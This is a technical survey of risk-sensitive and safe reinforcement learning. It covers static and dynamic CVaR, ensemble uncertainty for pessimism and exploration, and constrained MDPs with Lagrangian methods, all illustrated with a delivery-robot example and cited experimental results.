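When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, "the worst fraction" can mean two things. A static risk measure applies CVaR once, to the total return as it looks from the start. A dynamic or nested measure applies it at every step, to the next reward plus the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR[ r + γV(s′) ]

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that dynamic risk compounds the caution. Suppose the robot drives down ten corridors whose floors are wet independently of one another. At α = 0.1, the nested calculation treats every floor as wet, although the chance of ten wet floors is one in ten billion. If the robot keeps a constant speed, the worst tenth of its trips have just under three wet floors on average.

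Dynamic risk measures are time-consistent. If two plans bring the same reward today and the first is at least as good as the second from tomorrow onwards, whatever happens, a time-consistent measure must also rate the first at least as good today. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a proof that, under mild conditions, any measure with this property must have the nested, step-by-step form. Static CVaR doesn't have that form, and the plan it rates best at the start can rate worse than another plan halfway through.

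Two corridors are enough to show this. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, these are the best speeds under different rules:

| Rule | First corridor | Second, after a dry floor | Second, after a wet floor | Average over worst tenth of trips | Average over all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, with memory | 0.32 | 0.125 | 0.48 | 2.93 | 4.28 |
| Static CVaR, fixed speeds | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.27 | 4.13 |
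| Dynamic CVaR | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.81 | 2.38 |

The best static plan slows down after a dry floor to protect what the robot has earned. After a wet floor, the trip is already among the worst tenth, so the plan speeds up to raise the average within that tenth. In the second corridor, only the running return differs between the two cases, so a policy that sees just the corridor can't tell them apart and earns less in the bad trips. According to *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026), most static measures have this problem, except the plain average, the best possible outcome, and the worst possible outcome.

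A robot that recalculated its static CVaR at the second corridor would choose 0.125 regardless of what had happened in the first. An owner might prefer this too, because it is strange for a cautious robot to speed up after bad luck. The argument for static risk is that its value has a clear meaning, the average of the worst tenth of whole trips.

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compares static and dynamic policies with continuous actions. A simulated agent has sold an option on four bank stocks for about 12 dollars. Every day for a year, it chooses how many shares of each stock to hold, from −2 to 2, to offset what it may owe. Zhang and Godin trained one static policy and six dynamic ones on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Over the full year, the static policy lost an average of 4.16 dollars in the worst 5 per cent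 of cases, while the dynamic policies lost between 4.84 and 5.37.

The static policy did best over the period it was trained on, but the dynamic policies did better on shorter options. With six months to run, the static policy lost 4.35 and the dynamic ones lost between 3.64 and 3.98. With two months to run, the static policy lost 4.63 and the dynamic ones about 3.6. The static policy's full-year advantage also disappeared when training focused on the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, which Zhang and Godin suggest may be due to a shortage of extreme samples. They used one fixed random seed, so small differences deserve little weight.

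The dynamic risk figures are hard to interpret. For an option worth 12 dollars, one critic estimated a dynamic CVaR of about 137 dollars, more than eight times the corresponding static figure. An owner could not use that number to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

### Adding the running return to the state

An agent can optimise static CVaR with ordinary methods if its state includes the return so far. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) credits this construction to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). In the formula with the threshold y, once y is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below y, which is an ordinary average. The original state and the return so far contain everything the agent needs from the past, so a policy with no other memory can be optimal. An outer search then finds the best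 y, which is about 3.87 for the two corridors.

In this construction, every reward is zero until the end of the run, when the agent receives the negative of its shortfall. Learning is slow because the agent gets no feedback on which early actions mattered. Muni and colleagues also found that the standard update is guaranteed to converge to the right answer only within a narrow class of functions, and neural networks don't naturally stay within that class. Among bounded functions, the update's only fixed point is zero everywhere, which is useless for choosing actions.

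Their remedy rewards the agent at each step by the amount it reduces the shortfall. With a threshold of 3.87, a dry first corridor at speed 0.32 earns about 3.24, so the agent receives that amount at once and the shortfall drops to 0.63. If the second floor is dry too, the original reward is 1.25, but the agent receives only 0.63 because returns above the threshold don't count. The new rewards add up to the same objective, apart from a constant. The new update converges to the right values from any bounded starting point, and one training run covers every level of α. But the algorithms, value iteration and Q-learning, store the running return on a grid and take a maximum over actions, so they don't directly suit a robot with continuous speeds.

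### Shortcuts that optimise the wrong thing

Because a running return has no natural bounds, Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to track the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the level by however much the reweighting scaled the probability of what happened. If α is 0.2 and the reweighting makes a wet floor five times as likely, the level after a wet floor is 1, and the robot maximises its average return from then on. After a dry floor, which the reweighting makes less likely, the level drops to about 0.11. The result follows the same pattern as the plan with memory. Many later methods relied on this approach, until Hau and colleagues found decision problems in 2023 where it chose the wrong policy.

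Godbout and Durand explain why. The true static CVaR reweights complete histories, while the recursion reweights one step at a time, and the policy's later actions depend on the risk levels the recursion assigns. The two calculations agree only if those levels satisfy certain consistency conditions. Otherwise the recursion overestimates the CVaR, and a planner can choose a policy that is riskier than the estimate indicates. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. Their proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, but there is no obvious reason to expect a method that fails there to work on harder problems.

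A more common shortcut is to train a distributional critic and, in each state, take the action whose predicted return has the highest CVaR. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) showed that this rule can converge to neither the static nor the dynamic optimum. It can miss the static optimum because the agent starts again at α in every state and ignores what it has already earned or lost, and it can miss the dynamic optimum because the critic passes back the full distribution of later returns instead of their risk-adjusted value. In the two corridors, the rule happens to match the dynamic solution, with 0.125 throughout, so it misses the static optimum by a wide margin.

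Lim and Malik proposed a threshold that moves with the rewards received and a new distributional update to go with it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they didn't prove that repeated updates converge, and that the threshold inherits errors from the learned distribution it depends on. Luo and Delage left the method out of their comparison because it hadn't worked very well in earlier tests.

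### Learning from the worst runs

A policy gradient can optimise static CVaR without any Bellman equation. The agent makes N complete runs, finds the α-quantile q of their returns, and keeps only the runs at or below it:

∇CVaR ≈ (1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The outer sum covers the kept runs. Each has a return at or below q, so the update makes their actions less likely, and the runs with the lowest returns affect it most.

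With α = 0.2 and 20 trips, the robot would learn from four trips and discard sixteen. There is a 12 per cent chance that none of the 20 floors is wet, in which case the four worst trips are the slowest ones and the update raises the speed, however fast the robot is already going. Lowering α gives more protection against rare events but leaves fewer trips to learn from.

If the agent stumbles on a much better strategy, the successful runs have returns above the quantile, so the update ignores them. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. The gradient can also vanish if the worst runs all have the same return, perhaps because the agent never reached its goal in any of them. Rᵢ − q is then zero for each of these runs, and the policy doesn't change.

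Greenberg and colleagues addressed this by practising in risky conditions more often, which for the robot might mean wetting half the floors. That works only where the trainer controls the randomness. Luo and Delage instead add a second gradient that uses all the runs. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so raising a quantile picked at random from that range serves the same objective. Unlike CVaR, a quantile satisfies a Bellman-like equation:

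q(s, α, a) = VaR_α[ r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u, a′) ]

Here u is a random level between 0 and 1, so the quantiles of the next state together represent its whole distribution. After each reward, the algorithm finds the quantile level at which the remaining return would just meet the original target. Good luck lowers the level and bad luck raises it, as in the two corridors. The policy depends only on the current state, so it can't reproduce the full static optimum. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start.

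The experiments used three tasks, with ten training runs each. In the first, a maze, the short route crosses a cell with a very noisy reward, and a longer route avoids it. The plain CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy, while the combined method quickly settled on the long route. In the second, a lunar lander received a noisy bonus that averaged zero for touching down on the right-hand side. Only the combined method came close to landing on the left every time. In the third, a cart balancing a pole had to keep out of a noisy region. The plain gradient learned to stay out, but slowly. Two rival methods achieved high returns but often entered the noisy region.

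These results are good evidence that the extra gradient speeds up learning, but weaker evidence about safety, because Luo and Delage created the risk by adding noise to one part of each task. They left out two standard simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, because policies could earn high returns by wandering near the start, which made it unclear what would count as cautious behaviour.

### Worst Cases Policy Gradients

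*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) trains an actor using the gradient of the CVaR instead of the average return. It modifies DDPG so that the critic outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian return, which give the CVaR by a formula, without sampling. The actor and critic also take α as an input. Each training episode uses one randomly chosen α, so the user can later adjust the policy's caution without retraining it.

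A Gaussian can give a reasonable CVaR even when its shape is wrong. For the delivery robot at α = 0.2, it leads to a speed of 0.24, close to the correct 0.25. But at α = 0.1, it leads to a speed of 0.20, while the correct speed is 0.125.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated driving tasks, a left turn across traffic and a merge onto a highway, in which the policy controlled acceleration. The penalty for a collision was 50, a completed manoeuvre earned 10 plus a bonus for speed, and failing to complete it earned nothing. They first tried larger collision penalties, such as 1,000, but the car became so cautious that it often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. After training, they made the other traffic faster and denser and ran 100 trials in each of six new settings.

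The left turn went very well. At α = 0.1, the car completed every turn without a collision. PPO collided in 15 to 49 per cent of trials, and D4PG, a distributional version of DDPG that maximises the average, in 1 to 5 per cent. The results for the merge were less favourable:

| Method | Collisions (%) | Completed merges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0–1 | 1–7 |
| α = 0.1 | 0–1 | 5–11 |
| α = 0.3 | 0–1 | 43–57 |
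| α = 0.6 | 0–2 | 70–94 |
| α = 1 | 8–18 | 76–92 |
| DDPG | 1–5 | 95–99 |
| D4PG | 8–14 | 86–92 |

At low α, the car avoided collisions mostly by not merging, the same failure Tang and colleagues had seen with large penalties. Setting α to 0.6 was a reasonable compromise. DDPG, which has no risk measure, completed more merges than the new method did at any α and had few collisions. At α = 1 the new method should behave much like DDPG, yet it collided far more often. Some of the improvement at lower α may therefore make up for a weakness in the method.

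The paper's formula for CVaR also differs from the standard one for a Gaussian. At α = 0.02, the standard formula subtracts 2.42 standard deviations from the mean, while the printed formula subtracts only 0.79. If the code used the printed formula, the policies with the lowest α were optimising roughly the average of the worst half of outcomes. The measured collision rates would still be valid, but the α labels would be misleading.

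Tang and colleagues also ran the trained policies in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, without further training. In the left turn, collisions fell from 42 per cent at α = 1 to 24 per cent at 0.5 and none at 0.2. In the merge, they fell from 24 to 4 and then 2 per cent, and the car still completed 83 per cent of merges at α = 0.2. Caution helped most when the environment differed from the one used in training, as expected from the equivalence with altered probabilities. But the actor applies the same α afresh in every state, so Lim and Malik's objection to greedy CVaR seems to apply here, and the policy may not be optimal for either kind of risk.

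### A variance penalty without a second critic

Earlier variance-penalised methods trained a second critic to predict the variance of the return, and its errors could distort the actor's updates. Panda and colleagues replace this second critic with simple statistics. One version, random scaling, measures how far each value estimate has varied around its running mean during training. The other keeps ten copies of the value table, trains each on a random half of the data, and measures how much their estimates differ. The algorithm caps the result, multiplies it by β and subtracts it from the value estimate in both the critic's target and the actor's update.

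The first test of the method used a 12-by-12 grid with a patch of cells whose rewards are noisy but no worse on average. A Q-learning agent with random scaling learned to go round the patch. The variance of its return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, with little change in the average. In a version with continuous positions, an actor-critic agent reduced the variance by 40 to 50 per cent.

The larger test concerned a production line for superconducting tape, where the agent adjusts the current and voltage of a heater. Quality depends on the critical current, which is the most current the tape can carry without resistance. With random scaling and β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the critical current late in the run fell from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, and that of the return fell from 6.78 to 2.52. The average critical current also fell, by 6.3 per cent, from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes.

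Panda and colleagues ran this test on a model fitted to 58,240 factory measurements and divided each action into 16 steps. They added the noise to the model themselves and made it stronger near the heater's limits, so the result shows that the agent can find and avoid a noisy region, but not that a real line would behave this way. The statistics are also only proxies for the variance of the return. Disagreement between copies of a value table mainly reflects a lack of data, and at β = 0.01 the version that used it raised the standard deviation of the returns from 4.48 to 5.55. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, so it would hold even if the penalty were unrelated to risk.

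The same experiment shows that the policy with the lowest variance may not be the one with the best lower tail. With random scaling, the average return over the worst tenth of episodes was 50.77 without a penalty and 52.55 at β = 0.01. It was highest, at 53.43, at β = 1, although returns varied considerably more there than at β = 0.01. The standard deviation of the critical current was lowest at β = 0.1, at 9.6 amperes, so an engineer who wanted uniform tape would choose that setting over β = 1, which would be better for limiting the damage from the worst runs.

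## Caution and curiosity where data are thin

CVaR gives no protection against a hazard that is missing from the data. Many researchers think an agent is most likely to do harm when it takes an action whose effects it hasn't yet learned. Some want the agent to avoid such actions, and others want it to try them and learn. Both groups usually measure the agent's ignorance with an ensemble of dynamics models, each predicting the next state from the present state and action.

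### Training the ensemble

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced an algorithm called PETS, whose type of ensemble many later methods use. Each member is a neural network that outputs a Gaussian, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of the next state. For each component, training minimises

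(μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ²

summed over the recorded transitions. The first term charges the network for missing the actual next state s′, and charges less if the network predicted a large variance. The second term stops it from predicting a large variance everywhere. The two balance when σ² equals the average squared error, so the predicted variance settles at the level of noise in the data.

A single network of this kind estimates the noise in outcomes but not the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Far from the data, the variance it outputs can take any value. Chua and colleagues therefore train five networks, each on its own resample of the data, made by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N recorded ones. The networks' predictions are similar where data are plentiful, because the resamples are much alike there, and tend to differ where data are scarce.

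Suppose the delivery robot has made 20 trips and met two wet floors. Five resamples of its records might contain 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 wet floors, so the five models would estimate the probability of a wet floor as 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. If the 20 trips had included no wet floors, no resample could have included one, and models that only counted wet floors would all have estimated zero.

### Separating disagreement from noise

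The variance of the ensemble's combined prediction has two parts. The average of the members' variances is the noise, or aleatoric part. The variance of the members' means is their disagreement, which is used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

At a speed of 1.25, the five models' predictions of the robot's return have a noise variance of 340 and a disagreement variance of 12, so lack of data accounts for only about 3 per cent of the total variance. Chua and colleagues warn that an agent that explores wherever total variance is high may keep choosing noisy actions from which it learns nothing.

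Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list several measures that researchers have used as "model uncertainty". For the robot at 1.25, they give very different numbers:

| Measure | With these five models | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation any member predicts | 25 | 18.75 |
| Standard deviation of the combined prediction | 18.75 | 18.75 |
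| Largest gap between two members' means | 9.4 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the members' means | 3.4 | 0 |

On simulated robots, Lu and colleagues found that the first three measures tracked the models' true errors about equally well, with the combined standard deviation slightly ahead. Those robots move deterministically, so any noise a network predicts there reflects its failure to fit the data. On a random floor, the first two measures would stay high however much the robot learned.

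### Planning through several models

An agent can use its models to generate imagined transitions and train an actor on them, or it can plan each action afresh. PETS plans, in five steps:

1. Draw many candidate sequences of actions from a Gaussian.
2. For each sequence, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and move each one forward by sampling its next state from one of the models.
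3. Score the sequence by its total predicted reward, averaged over the particles.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the best-scoring sequences and repeat. This search is called the cross-entropy method.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again.

If each particle keeps the same model throughout, the planner can still separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Particles that share a model spread out because of noise, while the averages for different models spread out because the models make different predictions.

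PETS matched the final performance of PPO in fewer than 100 trials on all four simulated tasks. On one of them, a running robot called the half-cheetah, it needed an eighth as much data as SAC. On every task except balancing a pole on a cart, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best, followed by single probabilistic networks, ensembles of deterministic networks and single deterministic networks. The method of moving the particles made less difference. PETS averages over the models, so it is neither cautious nor curious. A robot that planned one trip this way would drive at 1.25.

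### How an optimiser finds a model's errors

Suppose the robot has tried only speeds up to 0.5, and one of its models has learned the dry-floor returns correctly but extends the wet-floor returns in a straight line. Those returns are 0 at speed 0.25 and −5 at speed 0.5, so the model predicts −35 at speed 2, where the true return is −140. The predicted average return keeps rising with speed, so an optimiser picks speed 2, where the predicted average is 14.5 but the true average is 4.

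If the robot could choose only between 0.25 and 0.5, this error would do no harm. But an optimiser that can search the whole range will pick the action where the error occurs, just as an actor learns to pick actions that its critic overestimates. A robot with many joints has far more untried combinations of actions where such errors can occur.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem, model exploitation, as the amount C by which a policy's predicted return can exceed its true return. The paper's bound on C grows with the model's worst error in the region where the agent uses it and with the number of steps the model predicts ahead. In the example, the gap is 10.5.

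An agent that can act in the world would drive at 2, find out that the model was wrong and correct it after one bad trip. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't make this correction, so it can keep fitting its policy to the same error throughout training. This is the main argument for pessimism when the data are fixed.

### One ensemble, three speeds

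If the floor is wet with probability p, the robot's average return is highest at a speed of 0.125/p. The mean of the five estimates of p is 0.1, which gives a speed of 1.25. A pessimistic robot plans with the worst model, p = 0.2, and drives at 0.625. An optimistic robot plans with the best model, p = 0.05, which gives a speed of 2.5. This is beyond the robot's range, so it drives at its maximum of 2.

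CVaR at α = 0.5 also gives a speed of 0.625, because it doubles the wet-floor probability from 0.1 to 0.2. The two rules give different speeds as data arrive. If the highest of the five estimates fell to 0.11 after 1,000 trips, the pessimistic robot would speed up to 1.14, but the CVaR robot would stay at 0.625, because more data would not make the floors less random.

Like CVaR, pessimism about the average return doesn't rule out collisions, since 0.625 is above the limit of 0.5.

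### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Finding the worst plausible model is hard when the models are neural networks. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead train the agent on a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is the uncertainty about the effects of action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is the standard deviation of the five models' average returns, it equals 2.19a² for the robot. The best speed is then 0.81 at λ = 1, and it drops to 0.625 at λ = 1.83.

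At each step, the model's error shifts the expected value of the next state. The gap between a policy's predicted and true return is γ times the sum of these shifts, with later steps discounted. If λu is always at least γ times the shift, the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return, and the agent maximises that bound. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the total penalty the other policy would incur. The policy that collected the data mostly visits states where the model is accurate, so its penalty should be small and the agent should do at least nearly as well.

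With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this theory sets λ at 99, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities would subtract almost a whole unit of reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ instead. They also can't measure the true error, so they replace u with the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, and this substitute has no guarantee. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as typically based on disagreement, but the original penalty measures predicted noise. With λ = 1 and unlimited data, a penalty on noise would keep the delivery robot at 0.31, whereas a penalty on disagreement would fall to zero and let it reach 1.25.

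The penalty helped in most of the experiments. Yu and colleagues used 12 sets of recorded data from D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated tasks, and MOPO beat the same kind of algorithm without a penalty on 11 of them. On the remaining set, from a hopping robot, the penalised agent scored 24 and the unpenalised one 56, while copying the recorded actions scored 112. In another test, they used records of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, but changed the reward so that it had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO achieved a return of 2,531, slightly above the best recorded run, while the unpenalised agent achieved 14. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the same type of penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

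MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, uses a threshold instead. If two members' predictions differ too much, the imagined run ends with a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is better, because it lets the agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, moved the penalty from training to planning. They trained PETS models to balance a pole on a cart, after deleting all records in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. The planner subtracted a multiple of the variance of the predicted states from each action sequence's score. Because predictions spread out over time, it divided the variance at each step by its usual size at that step. The agent spent less time in the deleted region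 but also earned less reward. The test had only three runs, and the models never learned from new data. It shows that a planner can detect and avoid a gap in its data, though the gap in this experiment was not dangerous.

### Adding it instead

If the agent can collect more data, the same quantity can serve as a bonus. The argument for this is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. An agent that acts as if a poorly known action were good will either earn a high return or learn that the action is worse than it assumed.

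Earlier optimistic methods searched for the best policy and the most favourable plausible model together, which becomes expensive when the state has many components. COMBRL avoids the joint search. As Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, describe it, the agent plans with a single model, usually the mean prediction, and maximises

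(r + λσ)/(1 + λ)

over the course of a run, where σ is the epistemic uncertainty about how the state will change. With λ = 0, the agent only pursues reward. As λ grows without limit, it ignores the reward and simply learns how the world works.

Iten and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total return lost over N episodes compared with the best policy. The bound is proportional to √(I³N), where I measures how much uncertainty the agent could meet along its path. For many smooth systems, I grows slowly enough that the average regret per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes that, with high probability, the true dynamics always stay within the model's margins of error. Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions, meet this assumption under suitable conditions, but neural networks may need recalibration. Because regret measures only lost return, a collision counts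 only as much as the reward penalizes it.

On two small tasks, a pendulum and a car that must rock its way out of a valley, COMBRL matched or beat the earlier optimistic method with about a third of the computation. It also reached higher returns than PETS on a range of simulated robots. The gains were largest where rewards were rare or the motors were too weak to reach the goal directly. The version that did not use reward did best on new tasks in all seven environments that Iten and colleagues tested, but setting λ too high hurt performance on the original task. *SOMBRL* (2025) maximises a similar sum and also includes tests on control from camera images and on hardware.

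The choice of what to measure matters as much as the size of the bonus. If the delivery robot's bonus were one standard deviation across its models' average returns, the robot would drive at 2, because those averages differ more at higher speeds. But a trip at 0.1 would show just as clearly whether the floor was wet. If the models predicted the floor's condition and the bonus measured their disagreement about it, the bonus would be the same at every speed and would not encourage the robot to drive faster.

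### Curiosity without a dynamics model

An ensemble of critics can also guide exploration. Luo, Sun and Song (2026), in *DF-ExpEnse*, use one to improve robot policies that have already learned from demonstrations. Since nobody can score every continuous action, they draw a set of candidates from the existing policy, which is a diffusion model, and choose the one with the highest value of

min Q + α × (standard deviation of Q)

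The rule scores each candidate action by taking the critics' lowest estimate and adding α times the standard deviation of their estimates. Using the lowest estimate guards against overestimates, and the added term favors actions on which the critics disagree. If two critics rate one action 5 and 5 and another 9 and 4, then α = 1 gives scores of 5 and 6.5, and the robot tries the second action. With only two critics, the lowest estimate equals the mean minus one standard deviation, so the score exceeds the mean only when α is greater than 1. In tests with three runs each, this rule led to faster learning than always picking the candidate with the highest estimated value.

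*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) adjusts the exploration noise and leaves the reward unchanged. Its agent, ADEU, draws each action from a distribution centred on its policy, with a spread that grows with its uncertainty about the current state. It therefore stays close to its policy in familiar states and explores more in unfamiliar ones. García and Fernández's PI-SRL does the reverse, adding noise in known states and falling back on a safe baseline in unknown ones.

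They added ADEU to TD3 and tested it on six simulated robots, with 15 runs each. One version measured unfamiliarity by how badly a network predicted the output of a fixed random network, and it beat constant noise on all six. Another, which used disagreement between critics, raised the average return on a humanoid from 86 to 512 but did worse than constant noise on three of the simpler robots. All these scores are low. The best average for the two-legged walker was 745, while plain SAC reached 4,854 on a robot of the same name in Ding and colleagues' comparison. The results may therefore reflect early learning more than final performance.

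The formula used in these tests also keeps the spread of ADEU's noise between half its maximum and its maximum, even in states where the agent has no uncertainty. For use near hazards, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis propose dividing the uncertainty by the expected cost, so that the agent experiments less where mistakes would do more harm. In a large grid world, this reduced average violations from 0.01 per episode to zero, but also cut the average reward by about two thirds. The agent had practised a safe policy near the unsafe squares beforehand, so the test doesn't show that it could have found those squares safely by itself.

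### Can a pessimist discover a good action?

The main objection to pessimism is that it can become permanent, because an agent that avoids an action for lack of data will never get the data that would show the action to be good.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows how penalizing uncertainty can make an agent too cautious, using a choice between two slot-machine arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the agent's records contain only that arm. Its models disagree about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first, so a large enough penalty on disagreement makes it choose the first arm every time. If the second arm always paid 1, the agent would earn about 50 over 100 pulls instead of nearly 100.

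The Bayesian alternative to pessimism is to maximise average return over all the models consistent with the data, using a policy that can draw on everything the agent has seen since it started acting. The agent trains on some models in which the second arm is good and others in which it is bad, so it learns to try that arm a few times and then keep whichever arm gives more reward. When the second arm is worse, the agent collects slightly less reward than a pessimistic one would.

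When this was scaled up, the critic again overrated untried actions, which pessimism was meant to prevent. Ni and colleagues reduced the overestimates by simulating much longer runs, often of 64 to 512 steps. The critic's target is the sum of the simulated rewards plus γ^H times the critic's own estimate after H steps. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. To keep the models' errors from building up, they used 100 models and ended each run once the disagreement between models exceeded the highest level found in the data.

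They then added penalties of different strengths to their method, called NEUBAY. These are the average scores on 12 D4RL datasets:

| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

Heavy penalties were clearly harmful, but light ones made no difference on average and helped a lot on some tasks. On one set of hopping data, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The comparison may also favour the unpenalised version, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for it in the real environment. This is common practice, but it isn't possible for someone who has only fixed records.

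Which approach is better seems to depend on the quality of the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behaviour and on 5 of 7 that mixed decent behaviour with reasonable variety. On 15 datasets of decent but narrow behaviour, it was among the best on only 3. An agent loses little by staying close to the records when they show a good way to act, but it has to go beyond them to do well when they show mostly bad behaviour.

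Experiments on the slot machines also carry little risk, since pulling a bad arm loses at most half a unit on average. If the second arm could wreck the machine, the choice would depend on how severe and how likely the harm was, and a cautious agent might be right never to try it. Some methods therefore combine optimism about reward with pessimism about harm, so the agent explores only where it can show that it will stay safe.

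Pessimism also doesn't always stop an agent from learning. The delivery robot finds out whether the floor is wet on every trip, at any speed, so its models converge and it becomes less cautious. But if it didn't know how much damage a wet floor does at speeds above 1, it would never find out by driving at 0.625.

As a middle course between penalties and bonuses, Frauenknecht and colleagues use the model only where it is reliable. Their agent ends an imagined run when disagreement passes a threshold or too much uncertainty has built up. They also found that switching models at random at each step, as one version of PETS does, makes the world look more random than it is, because it counts uncertainty from limited knowledge as noise. They instead combine the models' predictions, giving more weight to those with less predicted noise, and filter the disagreement out of each sampled state. With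 this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional controller.

For safe exploration, the same group treats leaving the reliable region as a second kind of failure, and trains a second policy to replace actions that would lead to either kind. They report about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit expected harm, but their method has no rigorous guarantee. As data accumulate, the reliable region grows and the second policy replaces fewer actions. But the region can grow only from its edges, so a good action on the far side of a large gap in the data may remain out of reach.

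## Limiting expected harm separately from reward

A designer who handles harm through penalties has to decide how much reward to subtract for each collision. The penalty needed to slow the delivery robot to 0.5, for example, depends on how often the floor is wet. Many researchers would rather have the designer state how much harm is acceptable and let the algorithm work out the penalty. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, find this more convenient for specifying many tasks, especially for machines that work around people.

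The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost C, which measures harm at each step, and a safety budget d. The agent must

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, usually discounted like the return. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose each collision costs 1 and the robot has a budget of 0.05 collisions per run. Every speed above 0.5 has an expected cost of 0.1, so the best single speed within the budget is 0.5, with an average return of 4. But the robot can do better by tossing a coin before each run and driving at 1.25 on heads and 0.5 on tails. Its expected cost is then exactly 0.05, and its average return is 5.125, the best possible within the budget.

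### Learning the price of a collision

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint back into a penalty, but learns how large the penalty should be. It combines return and cost in one objective,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and alternates between two updates. The policy climbs L, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of the step. The multiplier λ then changes according to

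λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while there is budget to spare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it a learned price of violating the constraint. Engineers can add it to PPO or SAC with few changes to the code, and the results are known as PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian.

The robot's two speeds tie at λ = 22.5, because 6.25 − 0.1 × 22.5 = 4. Suppose η is 10, the robot makes 100 trips between updates, and it always switches at once to the best speed for the current λ. If λ starts at zero and gains 0.5 per update, it reaches the tie after 45 updates. By then the robot has made 4,500 trips and had about 450 collisions, twice as many as the budget allows. The next increase in λ makes it slow to 0.5. At that speed it has no collisions, so λ falls again and the robot returns to 1.25.

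This alternation holds the long-run average at 0.05 collisions per trip, but neither policy is the one the designer wanted. If training stops while the less safe policy is in use, the robot keeps a policy that causes collisions at twice the allowed rate. A larger η would shorten the first phase but make λ swing more widely. A real actor also takes many updates to change its speed, so λ keeps rising while the robot slows down, then stays too high for some time.

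### The right price doesn't determine the policy

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that multipliers give the same optimal value as the original problem if the class of policies is general enough. For the robot, the maximum of L over policies is smallest at λ = 22.5, where it equals the 5.125 that the coin-tossing policy earns. If the robot had to choose a single speed, it could earn only 4, leaving a gap of 1.125. A Gaussian actor can't represent two separate speeds either, and it earns at most 4 within this budget. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can also appear when the policy must perform well under the worst plausible model.

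Even with no gap, finding the right multiplier doesn't determine what the robot should do. With a multiplier of 22.5, every mixture of the two speeds scores the same, including those that exceed the budget. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region. Choosing randomly among the available moves solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that the agent will learn to do this.

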